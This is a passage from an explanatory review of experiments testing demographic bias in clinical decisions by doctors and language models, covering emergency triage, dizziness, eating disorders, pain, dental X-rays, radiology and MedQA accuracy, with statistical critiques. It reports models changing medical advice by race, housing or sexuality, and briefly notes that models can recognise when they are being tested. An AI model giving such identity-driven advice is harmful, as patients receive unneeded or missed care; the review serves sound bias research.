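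Gonzalez and colleagues tried to recreate these pressures. Their 75 physicians interviewed Black or white actors by video, with little time and frequent interruptions. One actor played a patient whose heart trouble felt like stomach pain, and 28% of the physicians diagnosed a digestive problem. The physicians' IAT scores did not correlate significantly with the quality of their reasoning for actors of either race. The study was too small to rule out an effect of pressure, but it does not support the idea that adding pressure is enough to reveal a link between IAT scores and reasoning.

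Doctors may also guess what a study is about. Among the 67 residents who knew something about the purpose of the thrombolysis experiment, higher IAT scores went with more treatment for the Black patient, the opposite of the pattern among the other residents. Green and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors can correct for a bias once they are aware of it, but the residents could equally have wanted to look good to the researchers. They were also not chosen at random, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

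Either way, a minority of suspicious participants can hide much of an effect. Suppose that doctors who don't suspect the purpose treat Black patients 10 percentage points less often than white patients, while those who do suspect it overcorrect by the same amount. If 23% are suspicious, as in the thrombolysis experiment, the average gap is

0.77 × 10 − 0.23 × 10 = 5.4 points,

about half its true size. Besides showing each doctor only one version of the case, researchers can describe the study vaguely and ask at the end what participants thought it was about. Language models can recognise a test too, though researchers need other ways to check for it.

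### Why vignettes might overstate bias

A vignette may also exaggerate the effect of race because it gives doctors little other information about the patient. This leaves more room for statistical discrimination, in which doctors judge a patient by what they believe about the group. They should rely less on those beliefs as they learn more about the patient.

Suppose a doctor is guessing how likely a patient is to take a drug as prescribed. A simple model of the guess is

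estimate = w × (what the patient's own history suggests) + (1 − w) × (the average the doctor expects for the group),

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the doctor gives to the individual history. If the doctor believes that two groups differ by 10 points, otherwise identical patients from those groups get estimates that differ by 10 × (1 − w). After one paragraph, w might be 0.3 and the gap 7 points. After several visits, w might be 0.8 and the gap only 2 points.

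Green, Carney and Banaji wrote that they had designed an ambiguous case, as is usual in vignette studies, because a clear one would leave the doctors little to disagree about. Any gap in treatment that such a study finds between groups of patients therefore applies to difficult decisions about strangers. It could be much smaller in a clinic where most cases are routine and the doctors know most of the patients.

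More contact does not always help, because a longer conversation gives the doctor facts about the individual but also more chances to interrupt, misunderstand or disbelieve the patient. A vignette removes both effects, and the balance between them probably differs between conditions. Researchers therefore cannot multiply a gap measured on paper by a fixed factor to get the gap in a clinic.

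## Experiments that label the patient and compare a model's recommendations

In many experiments on language models, researchers add a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income" to a case and ask about decisions that have no answer key, such as how urgently to see a patient, which tests to order or whether to refer. As in experiments on doctors, a difference in the answers does not show which advice is better.

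Some models recommended mental health assessments far more often for homeless or bisexual patients than for patients without a label, while others rated the pain of Black and white patients almost identically. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in the labels, questions and comparisons that researchers chose.

### GPT-4 and disease stereotypes

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 four kinds of task: writing patient cases for teaching, listing possible diagnoses, planning tests and treatment, and making subjective judgements about patients. Some of the cases came from earlier experiments on clinicians. GPT-4's diagnoses and plans changed when the researchers changed only the patient's race or gender. For example, it was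 less likely to recommend advanced imaging for Black patients.

In the case-writing task, the reverse of a vignette, researchers name a disease, ask the model to invent a patient who has it, and count how often the patient is Black, white, male or female. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated this task with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model wrote 100 cases for every combination of 18 diseases and 10 phrasings of the request, for a total of 36,000 cases across both models. The researchers then compared the invented patients with American disease statistics.

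| Model | Excess of Black patients (median across diseases) | Diseases with an error above 20 points for some race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Zack and colleagues' figures) | 15 points | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 points | 14 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 points | 16 of 18 |

Both newer models also exaggerated sex differences, usually by inventing too many patients of whichever sex has the disease more often.

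These errors don't prove that the models have false beliefs about who gets sick. If 60% of people with a disease are women, a model that always describes the most typical patient will write only about women, even if it has the proportion right. Docking and colleagues think this may explain part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, 88% of the patients with high blood pressure that GPT-4 generated were men. Men are only about 49% of real patients with the condition, so a model that always chose the more common sex would have chosen women.

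If a model relied on such exaggerated proportions when making a diagnosis, it would adjust too much for race. Suppose that 40% of people with a disease are Black, compared with 14% of people without it. By Bayes' rule, learning that a patient is Black should multiply the odds of disease by 0.40/0.14, or 2.9. A model that used 80% instead of 40% would multiply them by 5.7. For a patient who isn't Black, it would multiply the odds by 0.20/0.86, or 0.23, when the right factor is 0.70. It would therefore overestimate the odds of disease in Black patients and underestimate them in everyone else.

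It is unclear how far models diagnose this way. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned that diseases were more prevalent in certain groups but gave no figures. Stereotypes in invented cases also may not carry over simply to decisions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models on four similar tasks, and the effects varied by model and task. One of them, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and judged that women needed less pain medication.

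### Nine models in the emergency department

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 500 invented emergency patients. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each case came in 24 versions, one with no demographic label as a control and 23 with a label for race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation. The models answered four multiple-choice questions about each version, for a total of 432,000 answers.

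The final article, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, had grown to 1,000 cases, with 32 demographic variations of each, and more than 1.7 million answers. According to *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary by the diagnostic research centre UCSF CODEX, the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled high-income than low-income.

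*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ subgroups six to seven times as often as for other groups. The models must therefore have recommended one for less than about 17% of the comparison patients, because six times 17% is more than 100%. The main differences remained after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

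Summaries of the article disagree about how often the labels mattered. UCSF CODEX writes that recommendations "often" changed, while Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) writes that the models "occasionally" altered decisions. Results from the 2024 preprint suggest that both descriptions can be right, because the effect depended heavily on the question:

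| Question | Models with significant differences | One of the larger differences from the control version |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 | Gemma 2 9B: "urgent" 6 points more often for homeless patients |
| How much testing? (4 steps, from none to CT or MRI) | 4 of 9 | Qwen2 72B: 0.22 of a step more for high-income patients |
| Where to treat? (4 steps, from outpatient to intensive care) | 7 of 9 | Phi-3.5-mini: 0.23 of a step higher for homeless patients |
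| Is a mental health assessment indicated? | 9 of 9 | GPT-4o: "indicated" 84 points more often for homeless patients |

A shift of 0.22 of a step is equivalent to moving 22 of every 100 patients up one step, for example from an X-ray to a CT scan.

The preprint describes the last result in the table as "73.3% more likely", which makes it sound smaller than it was. The percentage compares average scores, and the difference in scores was 0.840, so the control average must have been about 1.15 (0.840/0.733). An average of zeros and ones can't exceed 1, so the preprint apparently scored "not indicated" as 1 and "indicated" as 2. If so, GPT-4o recommended an assessment for about 15% of unlabelled patients and 99% of homeless ones.

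The effects on urgency were much smaller. Across all nine models, the labels Black, Native American, unhoused, transgender man and transgender woman each raised the share of urgent ratings by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. The final article used twice as many cases, so its estimates may differ. UCSF CODEX's statement that these patients are "much more likely" to be sent for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations fits the mental health results far better than the urgency results.

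The models recommended more advanced testing for high-income patients than for the unlabelled patients in the control version, and less for low-income patients, so both labels changed the advice.

### When the bias is too much care

In the emergency experiment, the models mostly recommended more care for patients labeled homeless, Black or LGBTQIA+. People usually worry about the opposite, that biased advice will deny patients care.

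Unnecessary care can harm patients too. A CT scan exposes them to radiation and may reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to further procedures. A hospital stay brings a risk of infection. A mental health referral can distract from a physical illness. If the advice for a man with chest pain changes because he is gay, his doctor may ask about anxiety when he needs a heart tracing. American doctors showed a similar tendency with middle-aged women in the 2000s experiments that used filmed patients with symptoms of heart disease.

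Some of the extra care could be warranted. A man with pneumonia who sleeps outdoors can't recover in a warm room, so admitting him may be sensible even if a doctor would send a housed patient home. Homeless people also have high rates of mental illness. That might justify a few screening questions, but it's a weak reason to order a mental health assessment for nearly every homeless patient, including one with a broken wrist. A patient's being bisexual is an even weaker reason to order one.

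The results on income are just as hard to judge. The models may have recommended unnecessary scans for rich patients or failed to recommend useful ones for poor patients, and nobody can tell which without deciding who needed a scan.

A model can also recommend more care for a group on one question and less on another, and averaging the answers into a single score could hide both differences. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) put the same four questions to OpenAI's GPT-5, using 500 cases, 32 labels and a control version. GPT-5 assigned higher urgency to several marginalised groups but recommended less advanced testing for them.

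The retest found that GPT-5, a newer model from the same company, was no improvement over GPT-4o in how much the labels changed its decisions. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for 100% of patients with several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41–73% for similar groups with GPT-4o. That increase alone doesn't show that the gap between groups grew, because GPT-5 may recommend screening more often for everyone.

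### Opposite effects in patients with dizziness

Some of these effects reverse when the medical problem changes. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (2026), Tessler, Omar and colleagues gave 12 models 100 invented emergency cases of dizziness. Each case had a control version and 33 labelled ones. The models answered five yes-or-no questions about each version ten times, for about 2 million answers.

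This time the models referred homeless patients for mental health care less often than unlabelled patients, by 7.7 percentage points. The gap was 9.1 points for patients labelled both Black and homeless, and 12.2 points for Black transgender women. The models also recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients, whereas low income had reduced testing in the emergency experiment.

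The question about mental health may have had a different meaning here. Anxiety can cause dizziness, so a referral partly reflects a guess about the cause. In a mixed set of emergency cases, the answer may depend more on whether that kind of patient is thought to need psychiatric help. If so, a label could make a model more likely to recommend an assessment in general but less likely to attribute dizziness to anxiety. The two experiments also used different sets of models, which may explain the difference in results. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

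Either way, models do not always over-refer marginalised patients. A developer who tried to correct over-referral by making a model less willing to refer homeless patients in all cases would have widened the gap in the dizziness cases.

As in the eating disorder cases, the labels mattered most when the cause of the symptoms was unclear and less when the case contained more diagnostic information.

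### Race, sex and eating disorders

The clearest large effects of race appear in the eating disorder experiment by McCalla and colleagues. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white ones when the symptoms were ambiguous.

The article treats odds ratios as risk ratios, the same mistake newspapers made about the 1999 catheterization experiment. It reports an odds ratio of 6.09 and calls Black patients "over 6 times more likely" to receive a depression diagnosis, but the rates were 62% and 24.8%, a risk ratio of 2.5. For Latino patients, it describes an odds ratio of 9.57 as "over 9 times more likely", but the risk ratio is 2.9. These are still large effects, and unlike the 1999 summary, the article prints the percentages beside the odds ratios.

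As in 1999, the averages hide differences between combinations of race and sex. In 720 answers to ambiguous cases about white women, the models never diagnosed depression. Half the white patients were women, so the rate for white men must have been about 50%, twice the average for white patients. When McCalla and colleagues analysed race and sex together, Black men had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than white men (odds ratio 0.48), which implies a rate of roughly 32%. The average for Black patients was 62%, so the rate for Black women must have been about 92%.

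| Patient | Depression diagnosed in ambiguous cases |
|---|---|
| White woman | 0% |
| White man | about 50% |
| Black woman | about 92% |
| Black man | about 32% |

The last three figures are estimates from the published averages and odds ratio. They suggest that the models did not simply associate Black patients with depression, since the association was reversed among men. According to the article, the clinical text was identical, character for character, within each pair. Even so, a gap of about 90 points between Black and white women, across ten models from five companies, is unusual enough that someone should rerun the cases before relying on it.

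The class label had a much smaller effect. The models diagnosed depression in 46% of low-status patients and 40% of high-status ones.

### Almost no racial gap in pain ratings

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found almost no effect of race or sex. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, since some models ran both with and without written reasoning, or in different technical set-ups. The patients were men and women described as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid.

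Most of the evidence comes from 50 cases in Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. On these cases, no group's average pain rating differed from that of white men by more than 0.17 points. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Six were significant under a looser correction within one configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest difference was for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men when it used written reasoning.

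A result like this could mean that the test was too weak to detect a difference, so Young and Matthews also checked how large a difference their data could rule out. For the Q-Pain pain ratings, they could rule out any difference much above a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise. Most differences in how often the models offered opioids were probably below 10 percentage points, but a few could have been as large as 16.

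They also measured each model's noise floor, which is how often its answer changes when researchers run the same prompt again. Google's Gemma 3, for example, changed its answer about a strong opioid in 17.9% of repeated pairs, and in 19.3% of pairs when the patient's identity also changed. Almost all of the changes in the second figure would have happened anyway, so that figure alone would overstate the effect of identity.

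A pilot version of the experiment would have found no bias simply because the cases gave the patient's own pain rating, which the four models in the pilot copied between 61% and 100% of the time. The researchers replaced the rating with behaviour, such as pacing or lying still in a dark room, so that the models had to judge the pain themselves. Even then, the models did not have to decide, as doctors do, whether to believe a complaint.

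The recommended opioid dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's race. For the same white man, the smallest Llama model recommended the higher dose in more than nine cases out of ten, while Gemma 3 did so in fewer than one in ten.

### Small shifts and an unstable control in dental X-rays

Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, also found small effects of race. They showed 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each image came with the same short history and one of ten combinations of race and sex, or one of two control versions. The models rated the treatment the patient needed on a five-step scale from monitoring to extraction or surgery. They also rated the prognosis and other outcomes.

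The researchers describe every shift on these scales as below 6% of one step, which is small, but perhaps not as small as it sounds. GPT-5.4 rated Hispanic patients 0.052 of a step higher for treatment than white patients, which is equivalent to moving about one patient in 19 up a step, for example from a filling to a root canal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Black patients a prognosis 0.055 of a step worse, and Gemini recommended treatment for them that was 0.026 of a step more invasive.

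The two control versions gave different answers. In one, the fields for race and sex said "Not stated". In the other, the researchers removed the fields altogether. The table compares how often the treatment rating changed when they removed the empty fields and when they filled them in:

| Model | Removing the "Not stated" fields | Filling in race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1% | 8.2% |
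| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 1.9% |

Removing two empty fields therefore changed the recommended treatment at least as often as adding an identity did, so most of the changes in the right-hand column may be unrelated to the patient's identity. The small average differences between racial groups are better evidence that identity affects the recommendations, because they come from prompts with the same format. They also persisted when the researchers used the other control version.

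The models also read the X-rays badly. Experts had marked an impacted tooth in 36% of the images, but Gemini and GPT-5.4 gave it as the main diagnosis in about 85%, so they must have been wrong about nearly half of the images. Claude diagnosed deep decay in 82% of the images, though only 46% showed it. A model that gives almost the same answer whatever the image contains is unlikely to respond much to a label either, so the result is weak evidence of how a competent model would behave.

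### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main differences between these experiments.

| Experiment | Labels | Compared with | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, preprint | Race, income, housing, sexuality, gender identity | Unlabelled patients | 84 points for mental health, under 2 for urgency (average of nine models) |
| Tessler and colleagues | 33 labels, including combinations | Unlabelled patients | 12 points for mental health |
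| McCalla and colleagues | Race, sex, class and others | Other groups | 46 points for depression (Latino and white patients) |
| Young and Matthews | Race and sex | White men | 0.17 of a point for pain, 10 points for opioids (Q-Pain cases) |
| Saravi and colleagues | Race and sex | Mainly white or male patients | 0.055 of a step |

The experiments disagree less when compared on the same patient labels. The pain and dental experiments tested only race and sex. In the emergency experiment, the effect of race on urgency was also small, and the biggest effects came from homelessness, sexual orientation and gender identity. Young and Matthews cite another systematic test of emergency triage, by Jarrett and colleagues, in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not.

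Some labels may also affect recommendations because medical notes rarely include them. American notes routinely mention sex and often race, but few notes about a sprained ankle mention that the patient is bisexual. A reader might assume that the writer thought this was relevant, and the recommendations of a language model trained on human writing may reflect a similar assumption. Researchers could test this by labelling some patients "heterosexual" or "housed". If those labels also increased mental health referrals, the increase would be at least partly due to the unusual mention of sexuality or housing, rather than an association with a particular group.

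The choice of comparison matters for the same reason. Suppose a model refers 10% of unlabelled patients, 30% of those labelled white and 32% of those labelled Black. Labelling a patient Black raises the referral rate by 22 percentage points compared with giving no label, but by only 2 points compared with labelling the patient white. Only the second difference is a racial gap in the usual sense, so audits that use an unlabelled control should also report results for majority groups.

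The format of the answer can make a small tendency look like a large one. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choices are. If a model is choosing between two answers, then

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T).

Suppose a label raises the probability of a depression diagnosis from 45% to 55% at a temperature of 1. At lower temperatures, the same change in the model's leaning has a bigger effect on its answers:

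| Temperature | Without the label | With the label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| 0.7 (pain experiment) | 43% | 57% | 14 points |
| 0.1 (eating disorder experiment) | 12% | 88% | 76 points |
| 0 (dental experiment) | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

This could explain much of the size of the eating disorder results. At a temperature of 0.1, a jump from almost 0% to 92% would require the underlying probability to move only from about 37% to 56%. McCalla and colleagues reran some of the cases at a temperature of 0 and got the same diagnosis 97.5% of the time. That check rules out random noise as the main explanation, but it doesn't measure how large the gaps would be at a higher temperature. Anyone using a product with similar settings would still encounter the gaps.

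A low temperature amplifies a label's effect only when the model is close to undecided. If a label raises the probability of an answer from 90% to 93%, the model gives that answer at a temperature of 0 with or without the label. This fits the weak effects in clear cases of dizziness and anorexia, and it may help explain the pain results. The expert who wrote the Q-Pain cases would have offered an opioid in all 50, and about half of the configurations tested on them offered one to white men at least 95% of the time. Cases where doctors disagree about opioids would be a harder test.

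Newer models may also be less biased, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender on the Q-Pain cases, while the models tested in November 2026 barely did. Young and Matthews suggest that developers have since trained models to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race. They did not test this, but it would fit the slight tilt in favour of Black patients. The eating disorder experiment used mostly older models, including GPT-3.5. But GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on the emergency questions, and the two reasoning models stereotyped diseases at least as much as GPT-4 on most measures. Developers may have reduced the most familiar form of bias, in which a model takes a Black patient's pain less seriously, without doing much about bias involving homelessness or sexuality.

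## Whether models become less accurate when identity is stated

When a model recommends a scan for one patient but not for another, someone still has to judge who needed one. Exam questions avoid this problem because they have an answer key. If a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when a researcher adds that the patient is gay, its advice has become worse.

Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Calibrated?* that labelling patients homosexual lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Labelling them heterosexual lowered it by 1.2 points, so part of the loss probably comes from adding any unexpected sentence.

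### Adding a sentence to an exam question

Most of these experiments use MedQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and then asks about the case, for example what the most likely diagnosis is. One describes a 75-year-old woman who coughs at night and gets short of breath when she lies flat. Testoni and Calixto inserted "The patient is Catholic" just before the last line, which asks what has happened to her heart muscle. The correct answer stays the same because her religion is irrelevant to the question.

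Researchers have to make sure that the answer key still holds after they alter a question. Testoni and Calixto left out children, questions that already mentioned religion or sexual orientation, and psychiatric questions, which they tested separately. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, had a clinician check every altered question.

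Even a carefully inserted identity label can slightly change the probability of a diagnosis. HIV is more common among gay men, so the label "homosexual" is a reason to consider it slightly more often. But exam questions usually contain enough other evidence to settle the answer.

Results are hard to interpret when identities are inserted carelessly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) used software to put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old white male presents with" in front of 150 questions. One question was already about a 25-year-old woman, and another had no patient, only the statistics of a drug study. Across six models, 20.3% of 5,400 answers differed from the answers to the original questions. This figure mixes the effects of race and sex with the effects of such contradictions. The researchers also didn't compare it with how often the models' answers change when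 the same question is repeated, so it includes an unknown amount of random variation.

### Sexual orientation and religion

Testoni and Calixto gave the models 2,364 questions in their original form and with one or two labels added. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

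| Model | Original accuracy | Heterosexual | Homosexual | Catholic | Homosexual and Catholic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.6% | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.2 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.8% | −1.5 | −3.4 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.5 | −4.2 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama 8B | 64.2% | −1.6 | −2.4 | −1.1 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 73.4% | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | −1.9 | −5.1 |
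| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The label "homosexual" lowered accuracy more than "heterosexual" did in every model. The largest drop was in OpenBioLLM, a model adapted for medicine, so medical training doesn't guarantee stability. The religious labels "Catholic", "Muslim" and "atheist" lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 1.3 points on average, about as much as "heterosexual".

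In the emergency department experiment, a label such as "bisexual" might have changed the advice only because medical notes rarely include one. Comparing the two orientations helps with this problem, because case descriptions seldom call a patient heterosexual either. If an unusual mention of sexuality lowers accuracy by about 1.2 points, the other 1.5 points of the drop are specific to homosexuality.

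The position of the label matters too. When Testoni and Calixto moved it to the opening line for four of the models, as in "a 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual", the average loss for "homosexual" fell from 4.1 points to 2.1. Perhaps a fact right before the question looks more like a deliberate clue. If so, the experiment overstates the loss to expect with an ordinary medical record, which contains many irrelevant details.

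Testoni and Calixto conclude that combining sexual orientation with religion often does more harm than the two separate effects added together. Their own accuracy figures support this only weakly. Of the 27 combinations of "homosexual" with a religious label (three for each model), 15 lowered accuracy more than either label alone, but only eight lowered it more than the sum of the two. OpenBioLLM's accuracy fell by 7.2 points when the patient was homosexual, but by only 2.7 when the patient was homosexual and Muslim. The effect of a combination is better described as hard to predict from the effects of its parts.

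The multiple-choice format may hide some of the harm, because the correct answer is always among the options. When Testoni and Calixto removed the options and let three of the models answer freely, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points with the label "homosexual" and by 0.6 with "heterosexual". In one case, the patient's kidneys were failing because of cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. GPT-5.1 identified this in the original version, but with the label "homosexual" it blamed HIV, which nothing else in the case suggested. Another model marked the free answers, and a clinician who checked a sample agreed with its marks 89% of the time.

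On 423 questions about mental illness and substance use, the two orientation labels had similar effects in the four models tested, although stereotypes about gay patients might seem most likely to do damage on such questions. A sample this small could miss a modest difference.

None of the nine models was a reasoning model or run in a reasoning mode, and all are older than the current generation. The strongest, GPT-5.1, was among the least affected, but the experiment can't show whether newer models are affected even less.

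### Confidence and the Brier score

A hospital might let a model answer when its confidence is high and send the other cases to a clinician. This works only if the model's confidence falls when its errors increase.

To measure confidence, Testoni and Calixto asked each question ten times, shuffling the four options each time, and looked at how well the answers agreed. The formula is

confidence = 1 − H / log 4, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

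where pᵢ is the share of the ten answers that chose option i. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1. A split of nine to one gives 0.77, and five to five gives 0.5.

The Brier score then compares confidence with correctness:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²,

where N is the number of questions, c is the confidence on each question, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. An answer given with a confidence of 0.77 adds 0.05 to the sum if it is right and 0.59 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive.

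The table shows the relative change in the Brier score for the four most accurate models. The last column gives the change in confidence, in points out of 100.

| Model | Original Brier score | Heterosexual | Homosexual | Homosexual and Muslim | Confidence, homosexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | −1.6% | +6.0% | +4.8% | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.08 | +13.6% | +29.3% | +26.8% | −2.6 |
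| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.12 | +9.0% | +10.8% | +12.1% | −0.1 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 0.10 | +13.5% | +32.0% | +26.8% | −5.5 |

The percentages are large partly because the original scores were low. For example, a 29.3% increase raises Llama 3.1 70B's score from 0.08 to about 0.10.

A Brier score can also rise because a model makes more mistakes, even if its confidence is as trustworthy as before. Testoni and Calixto therefore also calculated the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. For GPT-5.1 the error was 5.5 points, and the label "homosexual" changed it by only 0.01, but for Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 4.9 to 6.7.

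GPT-4.1 mini is more worrying for a hospital. With the label "homosexual", its accuracy fell by 3.1 points but its confidence barely changed. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a clinician would therefore have sent hardly any more cases, and would probably have missed most of the additional errors.

### How a small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers

A change in accuracy can understate how many answers changed, because answers that become wrong are offset by answers that become right. Suppose stating a patient's identity changes 70 of a model's 1,000 answers, 40 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, although 7% of the answers changed.

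The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which ignores every answer that stayed right or stayed wrong. Its statistic is

(40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) = 1.4.

A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce a value of at least 1.4 about 23 times in 100. With the label, 40 of the patients would have received a wrong answer in place of a right one. A researcher who reported only accuracy would have shown just a one-point drop that could be luck, and readers might conclude that the label had no effect.

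Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri added cues to one of three cultures (Indigenous Canadian, Middle Eastern Muslim or Southeast Asian) to 150 MedQA questions. Some versions stated the patient's identity, some added a cultural detail, such as symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque, and some did both. When the models also had to explain their answers briefly, 147 questions were usable. GPT-5.2 answered 134 of these correctly in their original form and 129 when the case said the patient was Indigenous and included a matching cultural detail. The published rates imply that nine answers changed from right to wrong, four from wrong to right, and one from one wrong option to another.

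Overall accuracy can rise while the model gets some questions wrong that it previously got right. When the researchers added only the detail that the patient was Indigenous, Llama 3.1 8B went from 97 right answers out of 147 to 103. It changed its answer to 38 questions, and 11 of those changes were from right to wrong.

Counting every changed answer has the opposite weakness, because models change their answers for trivial reasons. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1%. Rewording alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the apparent effect of gender. The 7% in the invented example would be worrying if a harmless rewording changed 1% of the answers, but not if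 it changed 7%.

Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri included a harmless change, a sentence about the patient arriving with a relative and showing identification. When GPT-5.2 gave only the letter of its answer, it scored 92.7% on the original questions, 90.7% with the harmless sentence and about 90.4% with a stated cultural identity. Stating the identity alone therefore lowered accuracy about as much as adding the harmless sentence. With both an identity and a cultural detail, accuracy fell to 86.4%. That is about four points below the harmless version, or about six questions out of 150, and the version with both cues also changed more of the text.

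Some of the study's other figures look wrong. When models explained their answers, the harmless sentence supposedly changed none of the answers from four of them. One of the four was Llama 3.1 8B, which changed at least 19% of its answers in every other version. The same sentence had lowered Llama's accuracy by four points when the model gave only a letter. The researchers may have scored the original answers twice by mistake.

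### Race and sex in radiology

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) found that a patient's stated race and sex made almost no difference to the models' diagnostic accuracy. The researchers used 286 difficult cases that the journal *Radiology* had published as puzzles for its readers, leaving out diseases that mostly affect one sex. They wrote eight versions of each case, in which the patient was an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White man or woman. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash named a diagnosis from either the images or a written description of them. The researchers tried three prompts and ran everything three times, which produced 123,552 answers for radiologists to mark.

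GPT-5 correctly diagnosed between 80.5% and 82.3% of the cases from written descriptions, whatever the patient's race and sex and whichever prompt the researchers used. It correctly diagnosed between 48.3% and 51.4% from the images.

Horiuchi and colleagues made 216 comparisons between races and 72 between the sexes. Ten of the race comparisons and four of the sex comparisons were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the models are biased, but they did not correct for the number of tests. With 288 comparisons and a threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results, the same number they found.

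The significant odds ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.19. The lowest was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which correctly diagnosed 25.8% of Black women and 28.9% of Hispanic women from images.

The researchers also point out that Black patients fared worse in four of the ten significant racial comparisons. But Black patients appeared in only five of those ten, and a fair coin tossed five times would land tails at least four times in 19% of attempts. The pattern is weak evidence by itself, though it would be worth testing in new cases.

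No version of the cases left out race and sex, so the experiment can't show whether stating them lowers accuracy for everyone. The cases had also been public for years and were probably in the models' training data. A model that has memorized the published diagnosis is unlikely to change its answer when the stated race or sex changes, so the effects might be larger in cases the models haven't seen.

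### Drug side effects and 25 personas

An experiment on drug safety found a much larger effect, but it provides little evidence about accuracy. Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025, *Robust or Suggestible?*) took 1,000 reports about cancer patients from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected side effects. They gave GPT-4o and Bio-Medical-Llama 8B the patient's age, sex, weight, disease and drug, and asked whether the patient would have a particular side effect. They also added one of 25 personas, such as "a homeowner" or "a person experiencing homelessness". The personas covered education, marriage, work, insurance, language, housing and religion.

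When GPT-4o answered as a general practitioner, its accuracy was 76.3% for homeless people and 51.8% for homeowners. Bio-Medical-Llama had a similar gap by education, with an accuracy of 73.7% for people without a high school education and 45.9% for people with a postgraduate degree.

However, somebody had reported every side effect in the data, so the correct answer was always "Yes", and a model that answered "Yes" to everything would have scored 100%. The figures therefore measure how often the models predict side effects. GPT-4o's higher score for homeless patients means that it predicted side effects more often for them, not that it judged their cases more accurately.

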